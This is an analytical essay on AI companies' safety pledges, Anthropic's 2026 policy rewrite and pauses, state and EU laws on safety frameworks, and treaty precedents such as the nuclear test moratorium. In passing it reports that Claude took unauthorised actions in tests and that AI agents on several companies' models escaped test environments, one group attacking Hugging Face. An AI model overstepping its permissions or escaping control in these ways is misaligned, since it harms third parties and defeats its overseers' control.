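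The critic has the stronger argument about the wording, but the same reasoning would rule out almost every voluntary pledge, since few companies give up the right to amend. People could reasonably have expected Anthropic to use that right for the kind of change it had talked about. Another commenter had expected it to adjust safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the if-then structure that made the policy worth supporting. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed to limit revisions to the details. He worked elsewhere when Anthropic made the promise, so his expectations are weak evidence of what its staff had told people in 2023.

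It is unclear how much harm the misunderstanding did. The commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. Karnofsky thought such claims were probably partly true but had seen few specific examples. If people did join Anthropic or defend it against critics because of the promise, the company gained staff or support in 2023 that it didn't have to give up in 2026.

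Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in a post on X in October 2026. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he cites that post to support his claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. To explain how good practices spread, he says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies become more interested in the policy after a few such messages.

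In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but wrote that at other times it doesn't do the right thing, or circumstances force its decision. Even a better record wouldn't fully answer the critics, because past sacrifices are evidence that the current leaders care about safety, and a commitment is supposed to hold even if leaders change or stop caring.

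### A threshold met in one document and missed in another

In November 2026 Anthropic made two statements about its automated-research threshold that were hard to reconcile. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it treated the threshold as met because of what it expected from future models. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks, it concluded that the model had not met it.

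Both statements could be true. Appendix A of the policy also covers models that Anthropic will have imminently, so a model in development might count before the released one did. Anthropic also has more reason to declare a threshold early in a prospectus than in a system card. Investors can sue an American company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, but there is no similar penalty for declaring a threshold late in a system card.

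Some readers found the second statement difficult to believe. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) titles the relevant part of its review "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". An outside estimate from the same month gives the objection some support. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

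That is close to the doubling in the policy's test, but METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier, while the threshold in version 3.0 used the 2018–2024 pace. If progress in 2025 was already faster than in 2018–2024, the increase over that earlier pace was more than double. But AI helps most with well-specified tasks, so overall progress may have sped up less. The company's pace also reflects the work of many models and people, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what Mythos 5.2 could do.

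The finding in the prospectus had few direct consequences. Under version 3.0, crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. Under version 3.4, crossing it could also lead to outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are all careful, and neither seems to have been true. Amodei wrote that month that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes how models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had escaped from test environments over the summer.

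Anthropic's prediction about incentives may have been right, since the company declared a threshold crossed once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But the public learned less from the declaration than it would have under the old policy, because Anthropic was free to carry on much as before.

### What stopped in November 2026

Anthropic had already paused some training that summer, after Claude took unauthorised actions in tests where the company had switched off its normal cybersecurity safeguards. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that Anthropic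 was the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal such a pause.

On 30 November, Amodei announced several further restrictions. News reports often merged them. Johnson, for example, described the release halt as lasting six weeks, but the six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

| | What Anthropic held back | What continued | What ends the restriction |
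|---|---|---|---|
| Release halt | general release of new frontier models | use of models already on sale | better misuse classifiers |
| Internal limit | full use of one frontier model by staff | limited use | further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining delay | pretraining of the next model, from November | smaller-scale research | January at the earliest, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
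| Waiting period | use of each new frontier model to research more capable ones | other uses | 14 days after training |

The release halt has no end date. Amodei said it would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which had fallen short of the standard that Anthropic believes more capable models require. The halt covers only general release, so on its wording Anthropic could still give a new model to selected customers. This exception is substantial because Anthropic already sells models both ways. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Anthropic published three weeks earlier, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved.

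Like the end of the American pause on gain-of-function research, the end of this halt depends on an event that the party imposing it can bring about. Anthropic loses sales while it holds back new models, so it has a strong motive to improve the classifiers quickly, but also to decide that a modest improvement is enough. It published no score that the classifiers must reach. The teams reassigned in the summer at least had criteria to meet, though outsiders couldn't see what they were.

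Outsiders also had trouble judging whether the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would probably reveal it if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. More people could now do so, because Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. These evaluators may be able to see whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans.

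Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In a footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), he added that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate that the pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low.

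Lifland expected the 14-day wait to matter more, although it sounds like a smaller step. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of its research, Lifland estimated, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. AI-assisted research compounds, so holding a new model back from it slows everything that follows. Delaying one training run, by contrast, leaves researchers free to keep improving the methods for the next. These estimates are very uncertain, but they are a good reason to consider what a pause covers before how long it lasts.

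### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic stopped in November, though nothing in version 3.4 clearly obliged it to. This counts against the fear that without a pause commitment the company would release whatever it built. The leaders' own worries may have been enough to make it stop, but they were also under pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described prominent safety researchers breaking with the company, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, and a coalition that had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

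Pausing was also less risky for Anthropic because its main rival had been slowing down too. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises to pause, but OpenAI, at least, did pause training.

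Anthropic also didn't face an investor revolt that might have tested its resolve. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. They may have risen for other reasons, since rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

It's harder to say whether the old commitment would have produced a longer pause. The automated-research threshold in version 3.0 used the same measure as the higher threshold in the 2025 policy, and reaching that higher threshold required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. Under the new text, Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 because of the models it expected to build, and it delayed a training run by six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. If the 2025 text had still been in force and Anthropic's security still fell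 short, it would have had to pause those models until it could stop such a theft, unless it invoked the footnote.

The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic clarified the threshold in July, and because under the old policy it would have had a strong incentive to say that nobody had crossed it. The new policy also gives competitors much less to rely on, because Anthropic begins and ends a pause at its own discretion. A competitor that knew Anthropic would stop at a certain threshold could plan around that and perhaps promise the same.

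Amodei's November essay does contain one promise to stop. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on the company's leaders changing their minds, whereas under the 2023 commitment a test result would trigger a stop, even if Anthropic did not welcome it.

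## What leaving costs, and whether exit terms change behaviour

Anthropic paid no fine when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and it needed nobody's permission. But when a company abandons a safety pledge, regulators can penalise it for breaking or misdescribing the pledge, investors can sue, and employees can resign. A company that openly rewrites its pledge faces hardly any of the legal penalties, most of which fall on companies that break a promise while claiming to keep it.

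| Law | What it penalises | Highest penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | not following or publishing a framework, false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | similar conduct | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
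| European Union's AI Act | breaking its rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's unfair competition law | misleading the public, among other things | $2,500 per violation | in force |
| US securities law | misleading investors | depends on investors' losses | in force, and strictest for public share offerings |

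### California fines a breach but not a rewrite

Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to California's Legislative Analyst's Office. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, according to the bill's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

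The law sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require anyone to approve the change. A company could apparently justify a change by writing only that its competitors had lower standards. But it must publish a report whenever it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took under its framework, so a careful reader might notice a weaker rule before the 30 days were up.

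The version California enacted allows only the state's Attorney General to sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about ten and a half minutes of sales for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a company that ran a model without the promised safeguards for 100 days might have committed one violation or a hundred. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million. A California Legislature analysis lists the reduction among the late amendments, along with an exemption for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

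A company can also keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the law covers. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with Senate Bill 53 and treats its scaling policy as voluntary, so breaking the policy might not breach that framework. But the law's ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. A company could therefore be liable under that ban if it ignored a voluntary safeguard while still advertising it, but not if it deleted the promise first.

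The law therefore makes it riskier for companies to break a commitment unannounced than to amend it, but it also gives them a reason to promise little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. If a company's framework is vague, those bodies have little to check.

The law could make exit terms much stronger, because it requires a company's framework to describe how the company revises it and requires the company to comply with that framework. If a framework included a six-month delay before weaker rules took effect, the Attorney General could sue a company that weakened a safeguard without waiting. The leading developers' amendment rules currently contain no such delay to enforce.

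### New York, Illinois and the European code

According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and reduced the penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

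New York could still end up stricter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. Those rules might settle questions that California left open, such as how to count violations. In November, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's Attorney General had set up a unit to enforce the act. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

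The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the code is one way to show that they do. Signatories to its safety chapter must send the European Commission's AI Office any update to their framework within five business days of confirming it and explain what changed and why, but they don't need the office's approval.

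A company that leaves the code keeps all its duties under the act. It loses a ready-made way to show compliance, so it has to persuade the Commission another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If leaving raised the chance of that fine by two percentage points, it would add $30 million to the company's expected fine, which is thirty times California's highest penalty for a single violation.

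That figure is invented. At least one large developer, Meta, decided it could operate outside the code and refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the safety chapter, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

### Promises as evidence in court

In July 2026, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below Senate Bill 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although it also counts some other harms. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

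California investigated OpenAI anyway, and its Attorney General announced a subpoena to the company in September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but doesn't mention Senate Bill 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and withheld details from investigators. No court has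 ruled on these allegations.

The older laws may appeal to prosecutors because the penalties can grow much larger. The limit is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson after a court counted more than 200,000 misleading communications in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Under that method, breaking a safety promise that millions of people have seen could be expensive.

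Deception law can sometimes limit rewriting too. In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information but did so anyway, then changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it already held. In a settlement, it gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed not to apply such changes to old data without consent. The customers had a claim because they had handed over their information under the old terms. Most people whom an AI safety framework protects have given the company nothing, so they would struggle to make a similar argument. A business customer that bought access because of a specific safeguard might have a stronger case.

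Once a company sells shares to the public, its investors can sue as well. Buyers can recover losses if the offering documents misstated a material fact or left out something important, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. For statements made after the listing, they generally have to show intent or recklessness. A 1% fall in the value of a $1 trillion company is a $10 billion loss, though investors would usually recover only a fraction of it.

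Investors must have lost money to sue, however. If a company drops an expensive safeguard and its shares rise, its shareholders have no loss to claim for, even if the public is less safe. Courts are also reluctant to treat general promises as statements of fact. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive violated the company's published ethics code, because the code was "inherently aspirational". An AI company's lawyers could respond to that ruling by replacing "we will" with "we aim to" in its commitments.

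### What states lose when they leave

In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined 493 international organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, and when other members had already left. Nationalism was not the main driver, though they had expected that it might explain many withdrawals. Their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) argues that states often leave to bargain for changes, and that leaving harms their reputation and their cooperation with others.

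The harm caused by leaving is difficult to separate from the harm caused by the reasons for leaving. A state whose interests have diverged from its partners' would probably have cooperated less with them even if it had stayed. Comparing its relations before and after the exit would therefore overstate the exit's effect by including some of the damage caused by the disagreement.

The finding that exits spread may be more relevant to AI companies. OpenAI removed its ban on military use in January 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and Google deleted its weapons pledge three months later. Each company had less to explain than the one before. But all three were also responding to growing military demand for AI, so they might have changed their policies in the same period without influencing one another.

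Share prices can be a misleading measure of a company's reputational loss, as Google's case illustrates. Its parent company, Alphabet, published its quarterly results on the day Google deleted the pledge. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7% the next day, but investors were disappointed by its cloud revenue and alarmed by its spending plans. Nobody could isolate the effect, if any, of deleting the pledge.

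### The resignations of autumn 2026

Employees can impose a more direct loss by resigning, because AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

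These resignations show that some people will give up a senior position over safety and that others will listen when they do. They are only weak evidence that staff punish companies for changing a written pledge. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment seven months before Coxon left, and Coxon criticised OpenAI just as much, even though OpenAI still had a rule requiring safeguards during the development of its most dangerous models. Both complaints seem to have been about the companies' general behaviour.

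The resignations also seem unlikely to have caused the pauses of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and Anthropic did so over the summer, before either departure became news. Anthropic's wider restrictions came afterwards, but they also followed its stock market listing, a protest outside its headquarters and California's lawsuit against its main rival, any of which could have contributed.

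A resignation can even make it easier for a company to rewrite its safety policy again. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the people who care most about quality leave an organisation, those who remain complain less. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to quit. If many did so at once, the companies would lose valuable researchers, but also the people most likely to object to a weaker policy or tell outsiders about it.

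California's Senate Bill 53 makes it somewhat easier for employees to object without leaving. A company may not retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law and reports this to the Attorney General. Violations include failing to follow its published framework. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments to the bill removed contractors. An engineer on another team who noticed a missing safeguard would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

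### Did companies keep their pledges?

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is still the most detailed test of whether companies kept them. The researchers divided the eight commitments into specific actions and scored companies on them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

Companies earned credit only for what they disclosed, so a score reflects both how much a company did and how much it revealed. An average of 53% could mean that companies kept 80% of their promises and disclosed two-thirds of what they did, or that they kept 53% and disclosed everything. OpenAI's high score covers a period when it was reportedly refusing its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, but that pledge wasn't among the eight scored.

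The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required each company to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed, so a fairer count is nine of the remaining seventeen, or 53%. Publication is also an easy requirement to meet, since the median framework met only 18% of Stelling and colleagues' criteria.

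The publication dates are the best evidence that a pledge's wording affected companies' behaviour. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks in the first half of February 2025, within days of the summit. Companies that were going to publish eventually wouldn't all have picked the same fortnight by chance. The deadline probably changed when they published, and it may have led some to publish that otherwise never would have, but it did not make the frameworks more demanding.

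Companies have suffered little when outsiders accused them of breaking the vaguer parts of the Seoul text. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the pledge. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute went no further because the text has no penalties or complaints procedure.

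### High compliance may mean that a pledge asked for little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to deter it. A 95% compliance rate could therefore occur under an effective treaty or under one that requires only what its members were already doing.

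Companies that sign a safety pledge also differ from those that don't. Suppose an industry has ten cautious companies, which properly test 90% of their models with or without a pledge, and ten hurried ones, which test 30%. Eight cautious companies and two hurried ones sign a pledge to test everything. The signatories test (8 × 90% + 2 × 30%)/10 = 78% of their models, and the others test 42%. The pledge hasn't changed how much any company tests, but comparing the two groups makes it seem to have raised testing by 36 percentage points.

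Now suppose the pledge does raise testing by 20 points at each hurried company that signs. The signatories' rate rises only to 82%, because most signatories are cautious companies that didn't need a pledge. An escape clause might then persuade all twenty companies to sign. If the pledge has the same effect on every hurried company, the signatories' rate falls but the industry as a whole becomes safer.

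| | Signatories | Non-signatories | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies sign and the pledge has no effect | 78% | 42% | 60% |
| The same ten sign and the pledge works | 82% | 42% | 62% |
| An escape clause brings in everyone and the pledge works | 70% | none | 70% |

Judging these pledges by compliance alone would rank the best one last. Comparisons of exit terms have the same problem. A company that fully intends to keep its pledge can accept strict terms, while one with doubts will ask for easier exit terms. Strict pledges would then last longer even if their terms had no effect on companies' behaviour.

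Laws based on existing pledges can have the same problem. In Senate Bill 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which analyses state bills up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious bills had failed and those that passed matched what companies already did. High compliance with such laws would therefore be unsurprising.

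Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had taken the opposing view in *On Compliance* (1993), arguing that states mostly intend to keep their treaties and that breaches usually result from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or the time it takes to change a society. On this view, clearer terms and technical help would achieve more than punishment. Parts of the AI record fit this account. For instance, Anthropic didn't know how to meet its own highest security standard, and a fine wouldn't have solved that problem.

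Researchers have also tried to measure the selection effect directly. Beth Simmons (2000) studied states that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade, and found that they imposed such restrictions far less often than states that had made no promise. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) corrected for which states chose to promise, and most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, comparing states that had been similar before one of them made the promise, and still found an effect. This disagreement concerned a simple promise with decades of data from many countries, while research on AI pledges has about twenty companies and three years to work with.

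A better defence of easy promises is that they can become difficult later. Anthropic's pause commitment required almost nothing in 2023, when the company's models were far from the thresholds, but a great deal by 2026. A pledge that matches a company's plans when it signs may still restrain the company once those plans change. A test of exit terms would need to establish whether it does, and compliance scores from the years when the pledge was easy to keep can't show that.

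### A comparison that could isolate the wording

To separate the effect of a pledge's wording from the effect of incentives, researchers would need to compare differently worded pledges made under the same pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic come close to this in 2026. They faced similar competition and similar security failures, but only OpenAI still had a written duty to protect its most dangerous models during development. Both paused some training, which suggests that shared circumstances mattered more than the text. This evidence is weak, however, because it comes from one pair of companies whose frameworks also differed in many other ways.

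Senate Bill 53 offers a better test, because since January 2026 it has required companies to justify material changes to their safety frameworks but not to their usage policies or ethical principles. Researchers could collect every edit that weakened either kind of document, from the same companies, for two years before and after the law took effect. Suppose that companies gave no reason for 60% of the edits to frameworks before the law and 20% afterwards, while the figures for the other policies were 70% and 50%. The unexplained share fell by 40 percentage points for frameworks and 20 for the other policies, so the estimated effect of the law is 20 points. Anything that made companies more open in general would affect both kinds of document and cancel out.

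This would test only a duty to give reasons. Hardly any AI company has adopted notice periods or priced escape clauses, but researchers could test them in race games where players sign pledges with randomly assigned exit terms. Random assignment removes the selection problem, although a player with a few dollars at stake may not behave like a company that could lose its lead.

Comparing documents is also difficult because companies can move a promise into a document the law doesn't cover. OpenAI moved persuasion from its safety framework to its rules for model behaviour in April 2025, five months before Senate Bill 53 became law. If other companies did the same to avoid justifying later changes, their frameworks would appear more stable while their promises became easier to drop. Researchers would have to follow each promise from one document to the next.

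## Commitments that several companies make together

A company that writes its own safety framework can only guess how its rivals will respond. Companies that sign a joint pledge can make each company's restraint conditional on the others', and they can agree that no member may change the text alone. The joint pledges that AI companies have signed so far contain almost no such terms. States have used them for decades, with mixed results.

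### Starting only when enough companies join

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was to take effect in January 1989 only if at least eleven countries had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. A participation threshold like this lets a party sign without being bound until enough others have joined.

Suppose there are six AI companies. A company that holds back its dangerous models loses 3 but makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to each of the six, itself included. A company that did this alone would end up 2 worse off, so none would start. Now suppose a pledge takes effect once four companies have signed. If three have signed, the fourth will join, because it gets 4 − 3 = 1 if the pledge takes effect and 0 if it doesn't. A fifth company would stay out, since it gets 4 as an outsider and only 5 − 3 = 2 as a member.

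| Signatures needed | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six | If one company will never sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 | the pledge can start |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 15 | the pledge can start |
| 6 | 3 | no outsiders | 18 | the pledge never starts |

A high threshold gives the best result but lets one reluctant company block the whole commitment. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. It still isn't in force because nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

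The threshold also has to apply after the pledge has started. If one of four members could leave while the other three carried on, it would leave, because its payoff would rise from 1 to 3. It would stay if its departure ended the pledge, since its payoff would then fall to 0. AI companies would probably also want to weight members by size, as the Montreal negotiators did, perhaps using each company's share of the computing power used for frontier training. Otherwise four minor developers could bring a pledge into force while the leading developers ignored it.

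### Answering a breach in proportion

When one member breaks a joint pledge, the others need a response between doing nothing and abandoning the pledge. A WTO member that wins a dispute may suspend its own trade concessions, but only up to the value of the harm it suffered. In 1999 the United States asked to suspend concessions worth $520 million a year over the European Union's banana import rules, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million.

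AI companies could copy this by lowering their own safeguards to match a rival's lapse, but the public would then be harmed by both the lapse and the response. Mistakes would also accumulate, as they can under competitor clauses, although a partial response limits the decline. Suppose two companies start at the full standard, and each overestimates the other's shortfall by e points. In each round, each company lets its own safeguards fall below the standard by a fraction r of its estimate. If both are d points below the standard in one round, they will be r(d + e) points below it in the next. With r = 0.5 and e = 10, the shortfall levels off at 10 points. With r = 1, which is exact tit for tat, it grows by 10 points every round.

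It would be safer for the members to suspend a benefit, such as the offender's access to their shared reports of attacks, than to suspend their safety measures. An outside judge would also help by reducing e. A company that hires an evaluator for its own framework can dismiss one whose findings it dislikes. Members of a joint pledge can appoint an evaluator whom no single member can remove, and who can inspect every member's systems without showing them to the others.

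### Is it legal for competitors to slow down together?

American and European law both forbid competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, and a pact to delay new products looks a lot like one. Safety is a weak defence for a joint pause commitment, because it relies on much the same argument that the US Supreme Court rejected in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, and the court refused to accept that competition itself could be the harm.

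Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, conceded that some forms of coordination that would slow AI development are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Companies have a few ways to reduce the problem:

- They can agree on safety standards instead of release dates. Courts have usually been more tolerant of standard-setting, especially when the procedure is open and outsiders can take part.
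- Each can make its promise separately to an evaluator or a government. This is weaker protection than it looks, because a court can infer an agreement if each company plainly promised only because the others would.
- They can ask for an exemption. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a voluntary agreement sponsored by the US government have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. Such an agreement must serve national defence, which the act defines broadly, and it ends after five years unless officials renew it.

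A favorable letter from the Justice Department would help less, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and private plaintiffs can claim triple damages.

The suspicion behind these laws is reasonable. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required. AI companies could likewise agree not to exceed a shared minimum standard. A pact can also preserve the leading company's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A government that grants an exemption would therefore need to watch how the companies use it.

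### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without signing a joint agreement. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but that it would hold off testing for the time being.

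The nuclear test moratorium survived because nobody treated a small breach as the end of it. But each government had made its own statement, so each could set its own terms for leaving. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government had said that it would not resume unless the Western powers did. The governments had not agreed on what counted as a test, and between January 1960 and August 1961 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which American officials considered permissible.

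France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and cited the French tests among its reasons. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and more than fifty others by early November, including the largest in history. It had obviously been preparing for some time. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but didn't begin a large series of atmospheric tests until late April 1962.

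The Americans needed almost eight months to respond in kind and got about two days' notice. An eight-month notice period might have removed the advantage of preparing in secret, though a government that wanted the surprise could have ignored it. President Kennedy concluded that the country should "never" again offer "an uninspected moratorium". The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 requires three months' notice of withdrawal and bans only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It leaves out underground tests because the governments couldn't agree on inspections.

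AI training is closer to the underground tests, since a competitor can't see it from outside. The moratorium still lasted 34 months, nearly three times as long as Eisenhower originally offered, so an informal joint halt can have some value. It ended when one party had both a reason to leave and a test programme ready.

### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions. Restoring sanctions would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. To avoid this, the negotiators agreed that if a participant in the deal complained of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A single veto of that resolution would therefore restore the sanctions, and Russia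 and China could not use their vetoes to stop it.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began exceeding the limits in steps, arguing that the text allowed it to stop performing "in whole or in part" if others had failed to meet their commitments. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, arguing that the Council's resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected this, and the attempt failed. A clause stating whether a party loses its rights when it leaves would have settled the dispute.

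France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. They offered to delay it if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks. On 19 September only four members of the Council voted to keep the sanctions lifted, short of the nine needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China declared the move invalid.

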